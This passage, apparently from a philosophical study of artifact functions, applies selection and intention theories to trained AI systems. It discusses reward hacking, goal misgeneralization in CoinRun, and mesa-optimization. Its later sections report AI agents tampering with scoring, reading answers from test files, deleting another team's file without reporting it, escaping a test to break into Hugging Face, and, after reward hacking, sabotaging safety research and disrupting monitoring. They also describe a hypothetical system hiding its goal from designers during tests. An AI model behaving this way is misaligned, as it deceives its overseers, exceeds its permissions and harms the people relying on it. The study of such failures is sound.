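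Selection theorists disagree about how to respond. Holm (2017), in *The Problem of Phantom Functions*, argues that the new definition can't supply a standard for artifacts to meet, and that it conflicts with Preston's own account of how copies of new prototypes get their functions. He prefers her earlier view. *Phantom Functions and the Evolutionary Theory of Artefact Proper Function* defends the view that an artifact's function is the effect that explains its reproduction, and argues that this view can account for the feng shui mirror after all.

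Some artifacts that can work have a similar history. From 1860, New York City required many tenements to have fire escapes. According to Bamford, many of these were badly built, flammable or blocked, and tenants mostly used them for storage, drying laundry and sleeping outdoors on hot nights. The fire escapes spread because a regulation required them, not because earlier ones had saved lives or because people liked having somewhere to sleep. The effect that explains the copying is the escape that lawmakers hoped for. Human purposes therefore settle the function in this case, and the record of actual performance would give the wrong answer.

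### Functions that nobody had in mind

One clear advantage of selection theories is that they allow an artifact to have a function that no designer, maker or user ever thought of. The sociologist Robert Merton called such functions "latent", meaning that they help a social system adapt without anyone intending or recognizing them. Artiga gives the example of a totem pole that strengthens a group's sense of identity, though none of the carvers need have had this in mind. Selection theories count this effect as one of the pole's functions if it helps explain why the group kept making poles, whereas pure intention theories can only count it as a side effect.

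Meeting the proviso takes more than showing that totem poles bring people together, since the group might have carved them out of respect for its ancestors and continued whether or not they had that effect. It requires evidence that the effect helped keep the practice going, for example that similar groups gave it up when it stopped uniting them. On Cummins's theory, the pole only has to help explain how the group stays together now. It then has the function of uniting the group relative to that explanation, whatever its history.

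Artiga tries to combine both approaches in his Dual-Aspect Theory. In the clearest cases of artifact function, people have reproduced things of that type partly because they have a certain effect, and someone who controls the object intends it to have that effect. An effect that meets only one condition is still a function, but a marginal one. Hammers meet both conditions, amulets meet only the intention condition, and the totem pole's uniting effect meets only the reproduction condition. He requires control because otherwise he could give the Eiffel Tower the function of a bird's nest by thinking about it in his living room. He accepts that the first totem pole could not have had its latent function, because an unintended effect must lead to copying before it counts as a function.

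Whether latent functions are functions in the full sense depends partly on whether they set a standard that an object can fail to meet. Suppose a new pole starts a quarrel that splits the village. On a selection theory, the pole has malfunctioned, as a diseased heart does. The carver might reasonably answer that nothing is wrong with it. An anthropologist could say it had failed, but the people who made it and look after it would not repair it or ask for a better one, as they would with a leaking canoe.

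Preston's argument about purposes needs cases like latent functions, where copying gives an artifact a function independently of people's purposes. But such independence is less common than one might think. MacIntyre notes that walkers keep a footpath open without intending to, since they only want to get where they are going. But they stay on the path because it is easy to walk on, which is something they want. So even if nobody planned the path's function, the walkers' purposes still determine it indirectly.

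Suppose instead that a chain letter threatens bad luck to anyone who fails to send on ten copies, and that people sometimes miscopy the wording. More frightening versions get copied more, so after a few years most of the letters in circulation are frightening. Frightening the reader now meets Millikan's conditions for a direct proper function. People copied the letter to avoid bad luck, and nobody had to want the next reader to be frightened. If the wording's function is to frighten, human purposes did not determine that function, even indirectly.

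An intention theorist will answer that frightening people explains why the letter spread but isn't what the letter is *for*. Biologists do speak of functions in comparable cases, as long as they specify whose function it is. Griffiths points out that oak galls result from selection on wasp genes, so they have a function for the wasp and none for the tree. He also describes genes that distort cell division so that they end up in more than their share of sex cells. One of them persists although it is disastrous for animals that inherit two copies, and Griffiths assigns its function to the gene, not the animal. By the same reasoning, frightening people would be a function for the letter and not for the people who copy it.

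## How training produces objectives that no designer chose

Copying gave the chain letter wording that nobody planned and perhaps a function that nobody wanted. Engineers can use a similar process and keep control of the function. They used evolutionary algorithms to design an antenna for the three satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 mission. Such an algorithm produces many candidate designs, scores each one with a formula called a fitness function, and varies the best ones to make the next round.

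A NASA document, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, describes the project. The engineers ran two algorithms with different antenna representations and fitness functions, and built the best antenna from each. During testing, the mission's requirements changed. The engineers adjusted the algorithms, mostly by rewriting the fitness functions, and within a month they had built and tested prototypes of two new antennas. One of the new designs launched on the satellites on March 22, 2006, and was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

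No engineer worked out the antenna's shape, but its function is easy to identify. People wanted a radio link, wrote that requirement into the fitness function, and ran the search again when the requirement changed. The search explains much of the antenna's structure, but human purposes still assigned its function. An antenna can also do little besides send and receive radio signals. If the engineers had left something important out of the fitness function, they would have had a poor antenna, and nobody would have suspected it of pursuing another goal.

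Training a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots, is also a search for something that scores well. Unlike the search for an antenna, which produces a piece of hardware, training produces a procedure that responds to situations, including some the developers never considered.

### From intention to behavior

A spam filter shows how the developers' purpose can get lost on the way to the finished system.

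1. The developers start with an intention, which is to keep unwanted mail out of people's inboxes.
2. They write down a specified objective, a number for an algorithm to improve, such as the share of messages that the filter sorts the same way as human labelers. A gap can already open here. This number gives the same penalty for hiding a job offer as for letting an advertisement through, though users care far more about the job offer.
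3. They collect data or, for a system that acts, build an environment for it to act in. A gap opens if this material can't distinguish the intended rule from some other rule. Suppose all the spam in the collection contains a link and none of the wanted mail does. A filter that hides every message with a link then gets a perfect score.
4. An optimization algorithm adjusts the network's internal values. If several rules score equally well, the algorithm may settle on one that the developers wouldn't have picked.
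5. The result is a trained system, which is a fixed procedure. Unless training continues, the specified objective has no further influence on what the system does.
6. People use the system in new situations, where rules that agreed on the training data can disagree. A friend sends a link to her wedding photos, and the filter hides it.

The gaps open earlier, but the developers usually discover them only at the last step. The right fix for the filter depends on which gap caused the trouble. For example, a better penalty for lost job offers would not fix the problem with the wedding photos.

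### Flawed objectives and flawed generalization

When the specified objective differs from what developers intended, a system can score well on it in a way they didn't want. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes it as satisfying the letter of the training but not necessarily its spirit. The problem is familiar in reinforcement learning, where a system takes actions and receives a number, the reward, for how well it did.

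Leaving something out of an objective can do more harm than one might expect. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which people care about two things, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), and the true value of a situation is *x* + *y*. Resources are limited, so only combinations with 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20 are possible, and neither amount can fall below zero. The best combination is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and an optimizer therefore maximizes happiness alone, it ends up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If it starts with 3 of each, its score rises from 3 to 4.25 while the true value falls from 6 to 4.25.

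In the model Neth uses, maximizing such a proxy always drives whatever the proxy leaves out to its lowest possible level. Neth points out that this isn't always harmful overall. For example, someone who starts with only 2 of each, worth 4, ends up slightly better off.

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the specified objective is exactly right. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe it in terms of two settings of a network's internal values, θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub>. Both settings do well on the training data, but they lead to different outputs in some new situation. Which one the developers get depends on the algorithm's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to find some solutions more readily than others, and on chance, such as the random values from which training starts. On their definition, a system's goal has misgeneralized if three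 things are true in the new situation:

- the system has the capabilities it would need for the intended goal;
- its behavior doesn't fit that goal; and
- its behavior does fit some other goal.

One of their examples is an agent (a system that takes actions in an environment) that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order. During training, the agent shared its world with a bot that knew the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this bot too, and kept following it despite repeated penalties that it could observe. It still avoided obstacles skillfully. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. This was also a failure to generalize, but only a failure of skill, since the agent no longer seemed to be pursuing any goal.

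In principle, developers can distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization by checking how well a system scores on the reward they wrote. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a system gaming its specification still scores highly, while one whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly because it is pursuing something else.

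Goals can misgeneralize without reinforcement learning too. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3, in which the model first asks for the values of the unknowns. Every example had exactly two unknowns. The instructions told Gopher to answer once it knew all the values, and it coped well with one or three unknowns. But when there were none, it still always asked at least one pointless question, such as what 6 was, before giving the answer.

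### What a system is optimized to do and what it optimizes for

Much of the vocabulary for these problems comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish what a system is *optimized to do*, which they call its purpose, from what it *optimizes for*, which they call its goal. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for an object that would do so. The cap itself doesn't search for anything, so it has a purpose but no goal. (Whether being optimized to do something amounts to having a function is a separate question.)

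Hubinger and colleagues use "optimizer" only for a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A training algorithm, which they call the base optimizer, qualifies because it searches through possible settings of the network's internal values. Most trained networks are not optimizers, but a network could be one, for example if it predicted the results of several plans and chose the plan that scored best. They call a trained network that is an optimizer a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below".

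The base objective is the standard that the training algorithm uses to select a network, so it is the specified objective. The mesa-objective is the standard that a mesa-optimizer uses to select its own outputs, so it is a learned objective. The behavioral objective is the one that the system appears to pursue, and it corresponds to the effective objective. A system can have an effective objective without a learned one. For example, a bottle cap has a behavioral objective of sorts, which is to behave like a bottle cap, though this is not useful to know.

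Developers face an *outer alignment* problem when the specified objective doesn't match what they want, and an *inner alignment* problem when a learned objective doesn't match the specified one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same score. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent might head for the red objects. Its objective would be *pseudo-aligned*, since it matched the specified one only in the training mazes.

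They also compare training to evolution, though only as an evocative analogy that they don't expect to survive close scrutiny. Roughly speaking, natural selection favored organisms that passed on their genes, yet humans have other goals, and some decide not to have children.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The red doors were a thought experiment, but Langosco and colleagues produced a real case with CoinRun, a simple video game that other researchers had built to test how well trained agents cope with levels they haven't seen. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, describes the goal of each level as collecting the single coin at its end. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and monsters, which kill it if it collides with them. Only the coin earns a reward.

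Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably, and the researchers then tested them on levels where the coin lay in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This happened consistently in ten training runs with different random seeds.

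The specified objective was correct, since the agents earned points only for coins. They could learn a different objective because "get the coin" and "go right" always led to the same place in the training environment. Langosco and colleagues think the algorithm found "go right" because it was easier to learn.

They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Randomizing just 2% of the levels made the failure much rarer, and randomizing more reduced it further. Shah and colleagues saw something similar in a game where agents collect apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on short rounds, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept hoarding shields after the monsters were gone, but agents trained on longer rounds with some monster-free time did not. In both games, the developers could have prevented the failure by anticipating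 the situation in which it would appear.

More varied data may not be the only remedy. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on levels with the coin at the end and then kept learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without further information about rewards. The agent learned to go for the coin.

A maze experiment shows that a new situation may not have one obviously correct response. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It had learned to follow color rather than shape, though nothing in its training favored either. They call this a misgeneralized goal only if the agent was *meant* to collect lines. So the judgment that an agent has the wrong goal depends on what people wanted from it. Whether the agent is also malfunctioning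 is a separate question.

These are early results from small networks in simple games. Each training run by Langosco and colleagues took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor.

### Cheating in language models

Developers of large language models also use reinforcement learning. A grader, which is a program or another model, scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may then learn to pursue whatever the grader rewards instead of what its designers intended. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking and has found that several of its most advanced models reasoned explicitly, at some points during training, about what the grader would reward.

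Researchers have mostly measured how often finished models cheat. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, including one that measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. That test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that the testers repeated each variant five times. They counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that undermined it, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

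The rates differ greatly between models. The table's figures come from Gray Swan's page, Faisal, and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
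| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The best models cheat in about one run in a hundred, so training doesn't have to produce frequent cheating. These rates don't show what objective, if any, causes the cheating. The agent that deleted the file may have been gaming its instructions, or it may have failed to check who was using the file.

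Cheating seems to be more common in tests of hacking skill. All five models that Britain's AI Security Institute tested cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Nobody had prompted them to. The institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope of a task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Another language model read each tested model's reasoning and actions and flagged violations. The institute treats its counts as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some. When asked afterward about what they had done, the tested models called it wrong less than half the time.

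Instructions reduce such cheating but do not eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. In these tasks, a model proves it has broken into a system by producing a secret string called a flag. Without instructions about cheating, the models produced the flag in 41.5% of attempts, but 37.1% of these successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the flag from the test's own files. Only 26.1% of attempts were honest solutions.

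Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately and, in the strictest version, listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more often when told not to. The cheating looks like specification gaming, because the check accepts a flag however the model obtained it.

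The Decoder's *Strict anti hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage* describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imagined bad actors, though nobody had trained it to do so. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a post on the weblog mbgsec, quotes the study's longer list of these untrained behaviors, which includes sabotaging safety research, disrupting monitoring and framing colleagues.

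The researchers limited this spread by telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable, while prompts that strictly forbade it made sabotage and lying more likely. One explanation is that a model that cheats when told not to also learns to disregard instructions, well beyond programming, whereas a model that cheats with permission does not. If that is right, the cheating spread for much the same reason that the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. The rewarded behavior fitted more than one general rule, and the training conditions affected which rule the model learned.

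### How researchers infer an objective

A claim about a system's effective objective is a hypothesis, which researchers test by finding situations where rival hypotheses predict different behavior. At least three goals would produce the same behavior in CoinRun's training levels: reaching the coin, going right, and reaching the wall at the end. Tests with the coin moved made the first goal an unlikely explanation. To separate the other two, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

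This reasoning follows Bayes's rule. Let τ be the record of what the agent did and *R* a candidate objective, written as a reward function. Then

P(*R* | τ) ∝ P(τ | *R*) × P(*R*)

The probability of an objective given the behavior rises with how likely the behavior is under that objective and with how plausible the objective was to begin with. On the training levels, P(τ | *R*) is about the same for all three goals, so watching the agent there, for however long, barely changes their relative probabilities.

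A system may also have no objective at all, so Langosco and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation. On one, the system is an *agent* that pursues some objective *R*. On the other, it is a *device*, a fixed rule *d* that responds to each observation with an action. They add up the probability of the behavior over all the candidates of each kind, weighted by how plausible each candidate was in advance:

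P<sub>agent</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> P(τ | *R*) × P(*R*)

P<sub>device</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> P(τ | *d*) × P(*d*)

Under their formal definition, a goal has misgeneralized if the system earns little reward in the new environment and its behavior there is, on average, more probable under the agent explanation.

Langosco and colleagues tested this method on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they had generated themselves so that they knew the right answers. Some paths went straight to the square where the goal had been during training, although the goal had moved. The method gave these a probability above 0.999 of coming from an agent. Other paths wandered at random until they met a memorized route, and for these the probability was about 0.07. Langosco and colleagues concede that the method has limited practical use, because it is hard to say in advance how plausible each objective is, and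 the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable for large systems.

Different parts of one system can also suggest different objectives. The CoinRun agent had an "actor", which chose its moves, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward lay ahead. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. In the levels with the passable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, while the actor went straight through. "Reach the wall" therefore best describes the critic, and "go right" the actor.

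Language models are harder to test because their behavior fits many goals. OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants it only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Shah and colleagues describe a more worrying pair of systems. One does what its designers intend, while the other has a different goal but is smart enough to know that its designers will penalize it for showing that goal. The two behave identically during training, so a specification that rewards only the intended behavior could produce either.

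Even after an incident, it can be hard to tell what goal a system was pursuing. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to InternetUA, the agents were looking for answers to the test. But agents trying only to learn how the test was scored might have broken in too, so the break-in alone can't show which goal they had.

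### Objectives or dispositions

Some researchers doubt that trained systems have objectives. Langosco and colleagues note that some of these systems may be better understood as devices, and Neth acknowledges that modeling AI systems as maximizing anything is controversial. A sceptic can add that a fragile glass is disposed to break when someone drops it, but breaking isn't its objective. Perhaps the CoinRun agent, likewise, is only disposed to produce certain moves in response to certain images.

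The agent's design gives this view some support. The network had no memory, so each move depended only on the current image, and it couldn't have been carrying out a plan it had made earlier. The actor and critic also disagreed, which makes it odd to speak of the agent as having a single objective.

A less demanding definition of an objective can answer the sceptic. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, follows Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a goal if attributing the goal helps people predict, understand or control what it does. Such a system typically seeks a certain state in many situations and returns to it after a disturbance. The CoinRun agent does something like this. It runs, jumps and dodges differently in every level, and "it goes right" summarizes the result far more briefly than a list of its responses to images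 could. On this test, the agent's goal is going right, although it was rewarded for collecting coins. That counts against Dung's remark that the reward function determines a reinforcement learning agent's goals.

A sceptic may object that the devices on Langosco and colleagues' grid were too crude to be serious alternatives to the agent explanation, because they responded only to the kind of square in front of them. A device that also responded to its coordinates could reproduce any path exactly, but it would need a separate rule for every square along the way, whereas the agent explanation needs only to specify the destination. The agent explanation would then be simpler, which is a good reason to prefer it but does not prove that the system represents the destination.

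This answer is enough for effective objectives but not for learned ones. Hubinger and colleagues hold that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not on its behavior. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization, and Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require a system to represent a goal internally. The evidence from CoinRun therefore shows that the agent had an effective objective but leaves open whether it had a learned one.

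The sceptic's position is weaker for some language models. Under stricter instructions, the cheating that Kouremetis recorded shifted from web searches toward probing the test's own infrastructure. A system that finds another route to the same end when one is blocked behaves much as if it had a goal. But the shift is a pattern across many models, and it may only mean that the instructions were better at stopping web searches than at stopping probing. OpenAI's evidence is more direct, because a model that reasons explicitly about what its grader rewards must represent the grader in some way. If that reasoning also guides its actions, the model comes close to having a learned objective, and not merely an effective one.

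## Intention and use-plan theories applied to trained systems

On the plain intention theory, the CoinRun agent has the same function whether it has a learned objective or only an effective one. Suppose a games company trains such an agent to fetch coins for players who get stuck. On Neander's account, the agent is for collecting coins because the company hoped it would do that and chose it for that reason. The agent keeps this function even while it runs past coins, just as a kettle with a burnt-out element is still for boiling water.

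The company is imaginary because the real case is less tidy. The reward function developers write may not match what they want. Langosco and colleagues call the coin reward the "intended objective", but they designed their experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, so an agent that fetched every coin would presumably have disappointed them. Taken literally, Neander's account implies that their agents' function was to illustrate a failure, and that the agents performed this function very well.

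On this theory, "going right" is a mere effect of the company's agent, like a light bulb's heat. The derivation claim holds, but too easily, because if an objective that nobody chose can't be a function, no trained system could count as evidence against the claim. As with the matchstick spacecraft, the theory also assigns the same function to an untrained network, as long as the company sincerely hopes that its random internal values will fetch coins.

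Makers' purposes can sometimes cover objectives that the makers never thought of. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent moved through mazes that contained keys and chests. It received a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) argues that a goal can make certain means necessary even if no designer specified them. For example, a system that plans far ahead where resources are scarce may have to acquire resources. An intention theorist can accept that collecting the needed keys is part of what the agent is for, because anyone who wants the chests opened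 has a reason to want those keys, but nobody has a reason to want the spare ones.

### Did the company make a coin-collector?

Thomasson's condition is harder to meet. Something is a coin-collector only if its maker intended to make one and largely succeeded, which means that the maker's work gave it most of the features that matter for being a coin-collector.

*CoinRun* reports that in levels with the coin moved, an agent trained in the standard way got the coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. According to the paper, the trained agent plausibly did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck. The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can pick it up without looking for it. If the feature that matters is going for coins, the company gave its agent little or none of it.

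In that case the company has not made a coin-collector. It hasn't made a "level-runner" either, because nobody intended to make one. It has made something of a broader kind that it did intend, such as a game-playing program. This result is odd because, as with the potter's clay, a maker who fails badly enough hasn't made even a bad example of the kind they set out to make. The further training strays from what the developers wanted, the less they can call defective.

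The company could reply that it succeeded completely. It may have intended an agent for a game with every coin at the right-hand end, and its agent reaches those coins reliably. Success then depends on whether the intention covered levels that the company hadn't thought about, and there may be no fact about that. Koslicki's telephone example raised a similar question, since Bell's intention could be described more or less broadly.

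A different worry is that the agent's features don't come from its makers at all. Mykhailov (2023), in *Philosophical Inquiry into Computer Intentionality*, argues that self-learning programs blur the causal link between the programmer and what the computer does. If the link were broken, even an agent that always fetched the coin would fail Thomasson's condition, because that feature would come from the algorithm rather than the developers. But developers can steer the result through the training data. When Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level, it learned to fetch coins wherever they lay. They gave it that feature deliberately, though indirectly, as a blacksmith hardens steel without knowing what happens inside the metal.

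Other people can also accept an object that its maker considers a failure. *On the Social Nature of Artifacts* distinguishes two ways an attempt can fail. Coleridge didn't carry out the actions he had planned, since he never finished writing down *Kubla Khan*. Georgia O'Keeffe carried out hers, but some of her early paintings didn't turn out as she intended, and she tried to destroy them. Museums now exhibit those paintings, and readers treat Coleridge's fragment as a poem. The games company is in O'Keeffe's position, since the training ran as planned and the reward was correct. If players decide they like an agent that dashes to the end of every level, their acceptance could make it a level-runner. Its function would then be to pursue an objective that no designer chose, but only because players had adopted that objective for their own purposes.

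OpenAI publishes something like a measure of success for its large language models. Its Model Spec describes how it wants the models to behave, and it tests how closely they follow the Spec. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If OpenAI meant to make an assistant that behaves as the Spec describes, "largely successful" seems to fit the later models and is more doubtful for GPT-4o. But Thomasson cares about the features that matter most for being a thing of that kind, and an overall rate doesn't show whether a model has them. An assistant could score 87% instead of 100% because it is sometimes too wordy or because it sometimes lies.

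### What the developer believes

The ICE theory doesn't require anyone to have succeeded. Under condition I, the company must believe that the agent can collect coins and that a use plan for the agent works partly because of this ability. The company believes both before anyone moves the coins. Its beliefs are partly false, but false beliefs can meet the condition.

After the company sees the agent run past coins, it no longer holds those beliefs, but it can write a narrower plan to use the agent only in levels with the coin at the end. It can then truthfully say that the agent has the capacity to run to the end of a level and that the plan gets players their coins because of this capacity. Relative to this plan, running to the end is a function of the agent. The developers didn't choose that objective when they trained the agent but relied on it afterward, just as somebody found a use for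 Spencer Silver's weak glue after he had made it.

Condition I also has a gap that hardly matters for ordinary artifacts. Half of the condition concerns what an object *can* do, and a kettle that can boil water will boil it when someone switches it on. The CoinRun agent has every skill it needs to reach a coin in the middle of a level, but it runs past the coin. So a developer might correctly believe that a system can do a task but wrongly expect that it will. The ICE theory covers this only in the other half of condition I, the belief that the plan will work, which is the more important half for trained systems.

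Developers of language models easily meet condition I for capacities such as summarizing a document or writing a program, but not always for the behavior they describe as ideal. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the latest Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. OpenAI can't ascribe full compliance to those models as a function, because it doesn't believe they are capable of it.

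De Ridder's amendment, which requires a person to believe only that an object *should* have a capacity, doesn't help here. It suited the case of a phone that a joker had sabotaged, but nobody has removed anything from OpenAI's models. When the company says that its models should follow the Spec, it is describing what it is still trying to build.

### What tests can justify

Condition C requires good grounds for these beliefs. The engineer at the coffee filter company had laboratory tests and some knowledge of how paper absorbs water. The games company has tests, but it doesn't know what procedure the network's internal values carry out.

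The company does know something about how the network was produced. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, adapts Kroes's distinction between structure and function to AI and divides the structure of a machine learning system into a training sample, a training engine that learns from the sample, and the resulting model. Only the model is obscure, so the company can look through its sample. It will find every coin at the right-hand end, which is a good reason to doubt that the agent has learned to look for coins.

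A developer who has read the research has a more general reason for doubt. According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires two conditions: training must be varied enough to teach real skills, and some other goal must match the intended one during training but not elsewhere. They think almost every real-world problem meets both conditions, though meeting them doesn't guarantee the failure. Because the ICE theory makes justification relative to what a person knows, a developer who has never heard of this research may be justified in ascribing a function to a system when a better-informed colleague is not.

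Tests alone can be enough to justify a claim about what something is for. People took aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and their doctors were surely justified in saying what it was for. But trials of aspirin support conclusions about later patients because their bodies work in much the same way as those of the people in the trials. Similarly, an engineer who has tested a kettle at sea level knows that it will work on a mountain, and she knows from physics that the water will boil there at a lower temperature. Developers of a trained network often don't know which differences between the test and later use will matter.

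Experience with one system may not help much with the next. In CoinRun, scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for Shah and colleagues' agent to find them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. As they let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around the corner, the agent did better in mazes with the cheese placed at random, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. A developer who had worked only on CoinRun would probably have stopped widening the region too soon.

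The safest course is to test a system under the conditions in which people will use it. On the ICE theory, this can be enough because a function is relative to a plan, so the company needs evidence only for the situations the plan covers. Its original tests already justify the plan for levels with the coin at the end. To justify a plan for all levels, the company would also have to test the agent with coins in other places, and even then it might miss something else that varies, such as the coin's color.

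Two features of trained systems limit this solution. One is that a trained system, unlike aspirin, might behave well only during tests. Shah and colleagues' hypothetical system that hides its goal from its designers would pass any test in which it expected a penalty for showing that goal. A developer who has reason to suspect such behavior needs another kind of evidence.

The other is that developers keep changing the systems. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treats the need for retraining as part of the nature of these artifacts. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes a program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, and the hospital's own engineers make further changes that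 the provider doesn't oversee. The program's accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree and want a new assessment. Ferrario argues that a system remains the same only if it has the same technical function, the same list of requirements for working properly and the same overall level of meeting them. For condition C, this suggests that old tests justify beliefs about a new version only to the extent that someone has checked that these three things haven't changed.

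Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal values compute, could give developers a structural account like the engineer's knowledge of paper. This account wouldn't have to explain the whole network. For the CoinRun agent, it would only need to show whether each move depends on where the coin is.

A partial account of a system's internal workings can mislead. Someone who had examined only the CoinRun agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, would have wrongly concluded that the agent was heading for the end wall. Since 2025, researchers have traced how large language models arrive at some answers. Such a trace can support or undermine a belief about how a model handles one request, but a use plan covers many requests. For now, interpretability can add to the evidence from tests that a system has a function, but can't replace that evidence.

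### Users as designers

Condition E requires that somebody has communicated the plan, and the games company can meet this condition with a page of instructions. A company that releases a chatbot also publishes instructions and examples, but people soon use the chatbot for things the company never planned.

Ferrario asks whether the intended purpose of ChatGPT is to answer questions, automate office work, provide comfort on a bad day, or possibly all of these. ChatGPT has a clear technical function, generating text in response to a prompt, but people also give it roles such as therapist or reviewer of scientific papers.

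Houkes and Vermaas noticed a milder form of the problem in 2009, when they wrote that cell phones and electronic organizers were acquiring so many features that they "play a role in many determinate use plans, or none clearly". Language models are a more extreme case, because their developers don't build in each capability separately, as a phone's maker does with the camera and the calendar.

The ICE theory can answer this easily because it counts anyone who works out a plan and passes it on as a designer. Suppose a teacher writes instructions that make a chatbot question her students in French and correct their mistakes gently. She believes it can do this, she has tried it with several classes, and she gives the instructions to her colleagues. She meets all three conditions for ascribing to the chatbot the function of examining students in French. The chatbot's maker may meet none of them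 for this function, because it has never heard of her. She is in the same position as the gardener who told the neighbors about beer and slugs.

One model can therefore have many functions at once. Houkes and Vermaas remark that toothpaste stops being toothpaste when someone fills a crack in a wall with it, but a chatbot doesn't stop being a French examiner when someone else uses it to plan a wedding. This makes it hard for the theory to meet the requirement that artifacts have only "a limited number" of enduring proper functions. The theory can restrict proper functions to those based on socially privileged plans, but few plans for a chatbot have that status, and it isn't clear who could confer it.

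A general-purpose model could instead be said to have a single function, doing what its users ask with text, but that function provides almost no standard until a user makes a request, and the standard for meeting the request comes from the user. A taxi also has a general function, taking passengers where they want to go, and a new address doesn't give it a new one. But a customer can judge any trip by whether the taxi arrived safely and on time. Writing a poem and finding a fault in a contract have little in common except that both involve text, so almost no such standard applies to both.

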